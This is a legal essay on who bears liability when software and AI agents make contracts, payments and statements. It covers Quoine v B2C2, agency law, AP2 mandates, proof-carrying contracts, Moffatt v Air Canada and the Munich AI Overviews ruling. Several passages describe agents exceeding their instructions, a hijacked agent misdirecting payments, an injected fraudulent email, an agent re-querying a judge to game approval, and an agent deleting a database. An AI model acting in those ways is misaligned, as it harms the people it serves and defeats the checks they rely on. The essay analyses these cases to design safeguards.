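Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other users have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Bitcoin and Ethereum.

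Over the next six days, the remaining orders gradually ran out. By the night of 19 April there were so few that the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers, who had borrowed Ethereum from Quoine, as unlikely to repay. The software then automatically bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, another trader. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum to use when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for 3,092 Bitcoin, compared with the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate.

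At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine warned on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the two customers had bought by mistake.

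### When a mistake undoes a contract

A mistake does not usually release anyone from a contract. Quoine relied on an exception called unilateral mistake, which applies when one side is wrong about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. The contract is then void, meaning that it never existed. Singapore's courts also recognise a version from equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results. This version applies when the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning that it stands unless the mistaken party has it set aside.

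The law treats a mistake about a term differently from a mistaken assumption. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he believed were old, but the farmer delivered new ones. If the farmer merely knew that the trainer believed the oats were old, the contract would stand. It would fail only if the farmer knew that the trainer understood him to be promising old oats.

### The majority looks to the programmer

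Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They found that the customers had not been mistaken about the terms, because the two programs had set the price and had worked as intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case this view of the mistake was wrong. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. But because its program was deterministic and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do, the majority looked at Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

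The trial judge had found that Boonen was not, and the majority agreed. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had already lowered it twice. The email came after the trades, so it could not show what he knew beforehand.

Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade through software and had not reserved a right to review the results.

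### The minority looks to a reasonable trader

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He believed that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have thought there had been a major error. Someone at B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as they looked at the trades.

Mance thought the majority's approach set an almost impossible standard, because Quoine would have had to show that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, or had believed that every trade at his price would be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the law should also be able to deal with a case where a mouse chewed through a cable and caused the same trades without any carelessness by Quoine.

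He agreed with the majority that the customers had not been mistaken about a term, so he relied on equity. Equity would let a court refuse to cancel a trade if, for example, an innocent buyer had since acquired the Bitcoin.

### A kettle for $10,000

Suppose the shop from the earlier sections uses a purchasing agent to restock kettles, which normally cost it $40 each. When a supplier's stock runs low, its website shows a placeholder price of $10,000 per kettle to put buyers off. The agent orders 50 kettles for $500,000. The shop's owner never imagined paying such a price and set no limit in the ordering tool's code.

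Under the majority's rule, the shop would probably have to pay. The agent accepted the price on the website, so the owner was wrong only about how the agent would behave. The supplier's programmer may well have known that only a mistaken buyer would pay $10,000, but chose the figure to avoid sales rather than to profit from them. The shop would have a better case if the supplier had set the price to exploit faulty agents, or if one of the supplier's employees had noticed the error before accepting the order. Even then, the shop would have to persuade the court that equity covers mistaken assumptions, a question the majority left undecided.

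Under Mance's rule, the shop could probably cancel the order, because anyone in the kettle trade would recognise it as an error and the supplier would lose nothing by keeping its kettles.

### Where the programmer's knowledge runs out

Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which quotes the $10,000 price while negotiating with the shop's agent. The supplier told its agent only to sell kettles at a good margin. Nobody at the supplier, the system provider or the model developer chose the price or knew about the offer, and the supplier's agent might have quoted $42 on another run.

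The majority's method does not work well here because it reasons backwards from a program's output to a programmer's decision. If a court looks only for a person who knew about the mistake, it may find nobody, and the sale will stand however absurd the price. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had warned that considering only a trader's knowledge when the contract was made would shield every firm that trades through algorithms. The majority answered them by considering the kind of mistake the programmer had in mind, but that requires a programmer who thought about the price.

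A court could also look at the agent's records. If an employee of the supplier had written "the buyer has misread the price" before accepting the order, a court would normally attribute that knowledge to the supplier. It is unclear whether a court would do the same if the words appeared in an agent's written reasoning, which does not reliably show what produced the decision. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

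The majority's view of the mistake is also weaker if the shop's agent misreads the price. Some countries write ten thousand as "10.000", which an agent could read as ten dollars. Then the software has not worked as intended, and the error concerns a term of the contract. The shop would still have to prove that the supplier knew of the error, or that it acted unconscionably when it ought to have known.

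The majority would count what the person running a program learns before the contract, if that person keeps the program running to exploit the mistake. A supplier that finds in 1,000 test runs that its agent takes advantage of confused buyers is therefore in a worse legal position than one that never tested.

Part of the majority's reasoning still applies to AI agents. A firm that lets an agent place orders has chosen to make contracts without reviewing them, and it knows that the agent's behaviour varies.

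### What the minority's rule costs

A price 250 times the market rate is easy to recognise as an error. But if a $40 kettle sells for $120, the cause could be an error or a shortage. Reasonable traders might disagree about which, so the supplier could not be sure that the sale was final.

Buyers could try to exploit this uncertainty. Suppose a shop's agent buys 1,000 kettles at $60 each. The shop could keep them if the market price rises to $80, but blame the agent and try to cancel if it falls to $30. Mance's test gives the supplier some protection, since a 50% premium is not an obvious sign of a breakdown, but the supplier might still have to prove that in court.

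Goods can also be resold before anyone notices an error. By the time Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that these sales ruled out cancellation, so Mance did not have to decide the point. In another case, a buyer that had resold the goods could have to replace them at a loss if the first sale were cancelled.

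### Statutes on automated contracts

In the United States, the main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text that states can adopt. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the Act to purchases by AI agents. Trellis' *Automated transaction* gives Ohio's version of section 14, which covers contracts between programs.

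The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which UNCITRAL describes in its guide as operating in a stochastic manner.

| Provision | Rule | Effect on the $10,000 kettles |
|---|---|---|
| US Act, section 14 | Programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions | The shop cannot escape merely because nobody saw the order |
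| US Act, section 10 | A person who makes an error while dealing with a program can sometimes undo it | Probably no help, because the shop's software made the error |
| Model Law, article 7 | An automated action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected | The order counts as the shop's |
| Model Law, article 8 (optional) | The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known this | The shop could probably refuse to pay |

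Section 10 mainly helps someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. The buyer must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. A consumer whose own AI assistant orders 11 kettles may not qualify, because the section refers to an error made by the individual. The section also applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it.

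Under section 10, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern other errors. American law may be more favourable to the shop than the Singapore majority's ruling, since many states let a buyer out of a contract if the seller merely had reason to know of a serious mistake.

In the official comments on the Act, an "electronic agent" is a tool, despite its name, and the intention to make a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. The Quoine majority took a similar view. But in 1999 the drafters already foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to decide how the Act would apply to them.

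Article 7 of the Model Law determines only whom a system's action is attributed to, not who is liable for it. If it is unclear who was using the system, a court can consider who deployed it, who controlled it and who benefited.

Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach. The shop would not have to prove a mistake about a term or any unconscionable conduct. But the parties can agree to exclude the article, and countries can leave it out of their laws. The Commission's working group also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from how the software acting for it was designed and put into use, but decided to leave the matter to judges. If nobody at the supplier saw the order, a court applying article 8 would still have to decide what the supplier should have known.

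The shop might also have trouble showing that the purchase was unexpected. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. They are writing about negligence, but a supplier could make the same argument under article 8. The argument would be stronger if the shop's own tests had shown the agent overpaying.

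### Actual and apparent authority

If the shop's buyer were a human employee, agency law would offer another way to decide the case. It covers people (agents) who act for someone else (the principal). An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act.

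Suppose the shop tells its buyer to spend no more than $5,000 per order but doesn't tell suppliers about the limit. The buyer then orders 500 kettles at $40 each, a total of $20,000. This exceeds the buyer's actual authority, but if buyers in that position normally place such orders, the supplier can hold the shop to the contract through apparent authority. An order for 50 kettles at $10,000 each is different, because the supplier could hardly believe that the shop had approved that price.

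The same approach would give sensible results for software. A shop that gives its purchasing agent a company account and a payment card leads suppliers to believe that the agent may place ordinary orders. A limit hidden in the agent's instructions would not affect a supplier who had no way to know about it, but a limit stated in a payment authorisation that the supplier can read might.

Software fits this framework only by analogy, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal and owes them loyalty. A supplier can usually sue a human agent who falsely claims authority, but it cannot sue a program. A software vendor, however, can be a legal agent. As Blycha and colleagues note, an American court in *Mobley v Workday* (2024) allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

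If software is only a tool, a firm could have less protection from its software than from its staff. Anything the tool does counts as the firm's own act, so the firm cannot argue that the tool exceeded its authority. The shop could then escape the $10,000 price if an employee had agreed to it, but not if a program had. The supplier could recognise the error equally well in both cases, so it's hard to see why it should gain from the difference.

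### Should the firm be able to escape?

The best argument for letting the shop cancel is that the supplier would lose only a windfall. It never expected to earn $498,000 more than the normal price on 50 kettles, and cancelling would leave it where it was before the order. Enforcing such sales would also encourage suppliers to set traps. If one in 100,000 visits by purchasing agents led to an order like this, a website with a million such visits would gain about $5 million. The majority's rule covers deliberate traps in principle, but a supplier could claim that its price was an innocent placeholder, and the shop would struggle to prove otherwise.

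However, the shop chose the agent and saves money by not reviewing its orders. It could have blocked the purchase at almost no cost by setting a price ceiling in the ordering tool's code. If the shop can cancel, suppliers will have to check the orders that it did not. The supplier may also have turned away other customers or paid for delivery.

Variation between runs also makes it hard to show that an order was a mistake. The shop might re-run its agent 1,000 times and find that it placed the disputed order only once. That would show that the order was unusual, but not that it was a mistake, because an agent may make a good bargain just as rarely. If rarity were enough to prove a mistake, a firm could disown almost any purchase it regretted.

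Cancelling a contract is easier to justify when the price is so extreme that no honest seller could take it seriously. The buyer should then compensate the seller for costs such as delivery. The case for enforcement is stronger for ordinary bad bargains, because the seller cannot tell an agent's error from a deliberate choice.

Firms can set this limit in their contracts. The shop and its supplier could agree that any order at more than three times the average price over the previous 90 days is void unless an employee of the buyer confirms it. If the average were $40, the limit would be $120, so an order at $60 would be final and one at $10,000 would need confirmation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for businesses that trade through automated systems (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The shop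 would still need a price ceiling in its own code, because its agent may buy from suppliers that haven't agreed to such a clause.

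## Payment mandates and proof of what was authorised

A supplier can't see a spending limit that exists only in the instructions to a shop's agent. It can check the limit if the agent carries a mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a common format for mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. The current version is 0.2.

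### What each party signs

Suppose a shop's manager asks an agent to buy electric kettles and stays at the screen to approve the purchase. In outline, the process in AP2's *Flow Examples* is as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket with the supplier's products. The supplier signs the basket.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the shop is buying, and the payment mandate covers how it will pay.
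3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows both to the manager. Once the manager approves them, for example with a fingerprint, the app signs them with the manager's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the card details. This company checks the mandate, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a token for the purchase.
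5. The agent gives the supplier the token and the checkout mandate. The supplier checks that the mandate matches its basket and starts the payment.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt. The supplier signs a receipt for the order.

In these examples the card network signs no mandates or receipts. Both mandates depend on a hash of the supplier's signed basket, so if anyone changes a price afterwards, the hash will no longer match. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

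AP2 allows the manager to sign the mandates, but it also allows the company that provides the agent to sign them with its own key after the manager approves. If the shop later sues that company, the company itself will have supplied the main proof of what the manager approved.

### Approval in advance

A manager who doesn't want to wait can sign "open" mandates, which set limits on a future purchase. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key. The supplier and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits.

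| | Manager present | Manager absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager approves | One basket, with its products and prices | Limits, such as a list of products and a budget |
| Who signs for the final basket | The manager, or the agent's provider | The agent |
| What the supplier checks | The mandate matches the basket | The mandate matches the basket, and the basket is within the limits |

An open mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without that key. A supplier that is unsure what the buyer wants can also require the manager to return to confirm.

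Ordinary code enforces signed limits, just as it enforces the refund tool's $200 limit. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discusses what should happen when a consumer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. If the consumer had signed that limit, the payment would fail.

One safeguard depends on the agent, which must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. If it broke this rule, two suppliers might each accept an order for the same kettles, since neither would know about the other. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

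### A hundred wrong kettles

Suppose the manager wants up to 100 electric kettles at no more than $45 each. AP2's standard limits can't express this directly. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines one limit on suppliers and one on products. The product limit lists acceptable product codes with an exact quantity, so an order for 80 kettles would fail a mandate for 100. Neither limit covers unit price, and the total budget goes in the payment mandate. Developers can define new limits, but the supplier's software would have to support them.

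The manager leaves out the product limit to keep the quantity flexible, and authorises the agent to spend up to $4,500 at one kettle supplier. The shop's customers want electric kettles, but the agent orders 100 stovetop kettles at $38 each, for a total of $3,800. Every signature is valid and the order is within every limit, including the price limit the manager had in mind.

A list of product codes would have blocked the order if the list had been correct. But the agent drafts the mandate, so it could put the stovetop kettle on the list under a title like "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres". If the manager approves the list without noticing, the agent's mistake becomes part of what the manager signed. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the user's request, which gives the manager a chance to spot the error. But a manager who approves many such summaries a day may stop reading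 them carefully.

### What a later reader can verify

In a dispute, an auditor can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the basket, mandates and receipts belong together. This is strong evidence of what the agent ordered, at what price and within which limits, but it doesn't show why the agent chose stovetop kettles. The best evidence that they were the wrong product is the manager's original request for electric ones, so the shop should keep that request and the agent's log with the mandates.

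The records are also held by different parties. The supplier has the checkout mandate, the payment companies have the payment mandate, and only the agent handles both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves out of scope how this evidence is stored, retrieved and used to resolve disputes. A bank that receives a complaint may therefore be able to confirm that the shop authorised a $3,800 payment without knowing what the shop bought.

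A signed payment can also be out of date. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a replacement recipient for each payment in advance, but allows only one replacement. The payer then chooses to replace the recipient of the 12 units. Before the payment system can verify that choice, a hijacked agent could send 12 units to the old recipient and the other three payments to their replacements. All 24 units would go to the wrong people, although the payer had signed every payment as an option.

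A limit of 12 units on replacements wouldn't prevent this, because three payments of 4 add up to 12. A limit of one replacement payment would reduce the misdirected total to 16 units. The advantage fell from about 17% to 3% on more realistic payment data. Zheng and colleagues ran their software test on a different payment system, and AP2's rule against reusing mandates may prevent some of these attacks.

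### Who pays for the kettles

Payment law mainly decides whether the bank was entitled to take the money, which depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. IMDA sees little difficulty when an agent follows its instructions, because a court can treat the agent's actions as those of the person who gave the instructions. Cases where the agent departs from its instructions or interprets them unexpectedly are harder. IMDA refers readers to a paper by Remolina (2026), a law professor at Singapore Management University, on when an agentic payment is "(un)authorised". The kettle order is hard to classify as either, because the manager authorised the agent to pay this supplier but never wanted this product.

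The law firm analysis Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) sets out the American rules, which depend on who is paying and how.

| Payment | Rule | Who would probably bear the cost of the wrong kettles |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Regulation E presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the login details, even if the agent exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
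| By a consumer's credit card | Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but lets the consumer dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The consumer, or the seller if the dispute succeeds |
| By business bank transfer | Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The shop |

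Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks clear enough. But after a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, the American Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) concluded that it was uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agentic payments.

Card disputes are riskier for sellers. A consumer who dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to claim that the goods were not as agreed, and if the card issuer accepts the claim, the seller usually loses the money. AP2 would help an honest seller, because the signed basket shows what the agent ordered. Regulation Z gives only consumers the right to dispute goods, so our shop would have to rely on the card network's own rules. A complaint that the kettles were "not as described" would probably fail, because the supplier delivered what the basket described.

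The card networks have begun to write rules for agents. Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Compliance probably protects these companies from Visa's penalties but not from claims by their customers. According to the payment processor Worldpay, the question of how sellers, card issuers and agent platforms should divide losses beyond straightforward fraud remains largely unresolved.

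Article 4A is the strictest of these rules for the customer. Suppose the shop and its bank agree that every transfer above $1,000 needs a signed mandate and a code from the manager's phone. If that procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the shop generally bears the loss even if a thief sent the order. The shop can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff or its systems, which would be difficult if the thief had hijacked its agent.

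Whether a security procedure is reasonable depends partly on the customer's usual payments and on the alternatives the bank offered. A procedure designed for a manager who sends three transfers a week may be inadequate for an agent that sends 300 an hour. But this argument wouldn't help the shop with the kettles, because it did authorise its agent to pay the supplier, and a better procedure would have confirmed the same payment.

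British and EU law is also based on the payer's consent, and banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. The law firm Ashurst notes that both frameworks allow a commercial agent to act for the payer but were not written with AI in that role in mind. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable thought liability was relatively clear for consumers who set precise mandates, and expected businesses to settle it by contract. The UK Treasury has signalled that its planned payment reforms will cover AI agents.

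The shop will therefore probably have to pay the supplier and seek compensation from someone else. It is unlikely to be able to cancel the purchase on the ground of mistake, because $38 is an ordinary price and the supplier had no reason to suspect an error. If the shop resells the kettles for $25 each, it loses $1,300. It could claim this from the company that provided the agent, but it would have to show that the provider had broken a promise. The sum is well below the $12,000 liability cap in the earlier example. Goodwin expects the outcome of such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The manager's typed request for electric kettles would help the shop, while a signed product list that included the stovetop kettle would help the provider.

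### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which the parties write their commitments in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with all of them. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock. Finding a proof may take a lot of computation, but a small, ordinary program can check it.

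In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

spent ≤ €2,000, and
passport recipients ⊆ {consulate}, and
rating of every booked hotel ≥ 7

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The hotel then receives a rating of 5, which is too low. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud, because both actions would break the contract.

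The budget covers all the agent's bookings together, whereas an AP2 mandate covers a single basket. Suppose the agent has spent €900 and tries to book a second hotel that costs €1,050 plus a local charge of up to €60. The total could reach €2,010, so the agent can't prove that it will stay within €2,000, and the Airlock would refuse the booking. Because the Airlock's guarantee covers every possible outcome, it will sometimes block a harmless action, as it would here if the charge turned out to be only €20.

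### Which commitments a machine can check

| Commitment | Can the contract express it? |
|---|---|
| Spend no more than €2,000, including fees | Yes |
| Send the passport only to the consulate | Yes |
| Pay the agency once the hotels are booked and the visa is granted | Yes, if the booking and visa records are accurate |
| Choose a hotel that suits a family | Only by appointing an "expert" to judge |
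| Buy what the manager had in mind | Only as far as the manager can state it precisely |

The expert is a procedure that the parties choose when they sign, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt. Under the contract, its verdict counts as the truth. The system records each verdict, so the agent can't keep asking about the same hotel until it gets a better answer, but it can still ask about other hotels. If the expert wrongly approves 5% of unsuitable hotels and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 unsuitable hotels has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

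A proof is also only as reliable as the information behind it. If the supplier's catalogue lists a stovetop kettle as electric, the agent can prove that it is buying an electric kettle and still order the wrong one. Ciliberto and colleagues also accept that enforcing a contract cannot fix a contract whose terms are wrong. If the shop's contract specifies only kettles at up to $45 each, without requiring them to be electric, the stovetop order passes with a valid proof.

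Adding the word "electric" would prevent that mistake, but someone has to think of it first. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking meets every requirement the traveller stated, but few travellers would think to state how long they need between flights. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable templates for common tasks, which could include such requirements once someone has discovered them through a mistake. For a single $3,800 order, it is easier for the manager to check the final basket before the agent pays.

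## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI acted alone

A payment mandate can limit what an agent spends, but an agent can also cost its owner money by telling a customer something false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake. The airline had denied liability for anything the chatbot told customers.

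### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But its answer linked to a page of the website stating that the airline did not accept applications after the trip.

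Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back. An Air Canada employee said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November, but months of emails produced no refund. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

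Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This well-known phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, which was broader because it would also have covered human staff. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

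Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was wrong, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

The finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than today's agents. A firm that could show it had carefully tested its chatbot in thousands of conversations might persuade another court that it had taken reasonable care.

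The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because Rivers added up the two full fares to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and one of the reduced fares to $474.23 instead of $464.23. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal handles small claims and can accept evidence that a court would not. Its decisions do not bind other courts, although other judges may find the reasoning persuasive.

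### Google's own words

A German court has since held a company responsible for an AI's statements without finding that the company had been careless. On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich granted two related publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026).

In January, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the name of the publishers' online shop. That search produced an AI Overview, a generated summary of the search results, which began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI had linked the publishers to unrelated companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

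German courts had previously required search engines to act only when someone reported an obvious violation, so they didn't have to check the pages they linked to. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because Google's AI had written the summary in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages made. The owners of those pages had never made the false statements, so the publishers could not have sued them and would have had no effective remedy unless Google was responsible. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

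Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement doesn't normally become lawful because readers could look up the truth. The same principle already applies in German law to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

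| | Moffatt v Air Canada | The Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who complained | A customer who relied on the statement | Two firms that the statement was about |
| Did they have to prove carelessness? | Yes | No |
| Result | $812.02 | An order not to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach |
| Could the reader have checked? | Yes, but a customer need not check one page against another | Yes, but this did not excuse the statement |

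The court did not award damages, which in German law usually depend on fault. It also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that Google said its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal, so the ruling may not stand.

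### The defence that California bars

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had in mind cases where AI had encouraged children to harm themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)), but the wording also covers a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

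The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The section does not make anyone liable, so a victim still has to prove a claim such as negligence. It expressly preserves other defences, including those based on evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant show that another person or company was partly at fault.

Suppose the refund agent promises a customer an $80 refund that the shop's policy does not allow, and the customer sues when the shop refuses to pay.

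| What the shop argues | Does the section allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided this by itself, so we are not responsible" | No |
| "The customer had already bought the kettle, so the promise caused no loss" | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would say this" | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The system provider's careless update was partly to blame" | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

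The first and third arguments can be hard to tell apart. A shop that can no longer blame the agent's autonomy may instead use the same evidence to argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. If the agent answered correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 test conversations, the shop could say it had no reason to expect an error in this customer's conversation. But the customer could reply that, given those results, the shop should have expected about ten wrong answers in every 10,000 conversations.

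The US government has taken a similar position without a new law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the main US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies describe agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) also reports that Ferguson holds the human operators accountable.

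Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool does what someone told it to do, but nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete a database. The speech also created no new rights for customers, who cannot sue under the FTC Act. Other laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable.

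### The case for holding firms to what their agents say

Customers would be better protected if a firm had to stand by whatever its agent told them, even if the firm had been careful. In their essay *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that agents should be treated like staff. A company has to honour a contract that its human representative signs in its name, and it is liable if its human writers publish something false. Excusing the same mistakes when software makes them would reward firms for replacing people with AI. Schneier and Sanders also object to firms honouring their chatbots' statements only when it suits them.

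The firm can also absorb the loss more easily. Suppose the refund agent wrongly promises an $80 refund in 50 of its 10,000 conversations a year. Honouring all 50 promises would cost the shop $4,000, or 40 cents per conversation, which it could add to its prices. If the shop refuses, each of the 50 customers loses $80 because of an error they could neither predict nor prevent. Having to pay the $4,000 also gives the shop a reason to improve the agent.

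This rule would go further than the Moffatt decision, which required a finding of carelessness. It would also need limits, because a chatbot's offer of a one-dollar flight should not bind the airline, just as an employee's would not.

Variation between runs also lets a customer keep asking until the agent makes the wrong promise. If it does so in 0.5% of conversations, someone who starts 200 conversations has a 63% chance of receiving that promise at least once. They could then save that answer and discard the others. Requiring reasonable reliance would solve this, since nobody can reasonably rely on one yes after 150 refusals, but the shop would need to have kept records of the refusals.

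Liability could also make some products too expensive to offer. Schneier and Sanders accept that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews. They cite tests that found errors in about 10% of overviews, which they calculate would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second across more than five trillion Google searches a year. The real number is lower, because the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Most errors harm nobody, but some do. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier and Sanders think it would be good if liability forced Google to make such errors exceedingly rare.

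### Small firms and disclaimers

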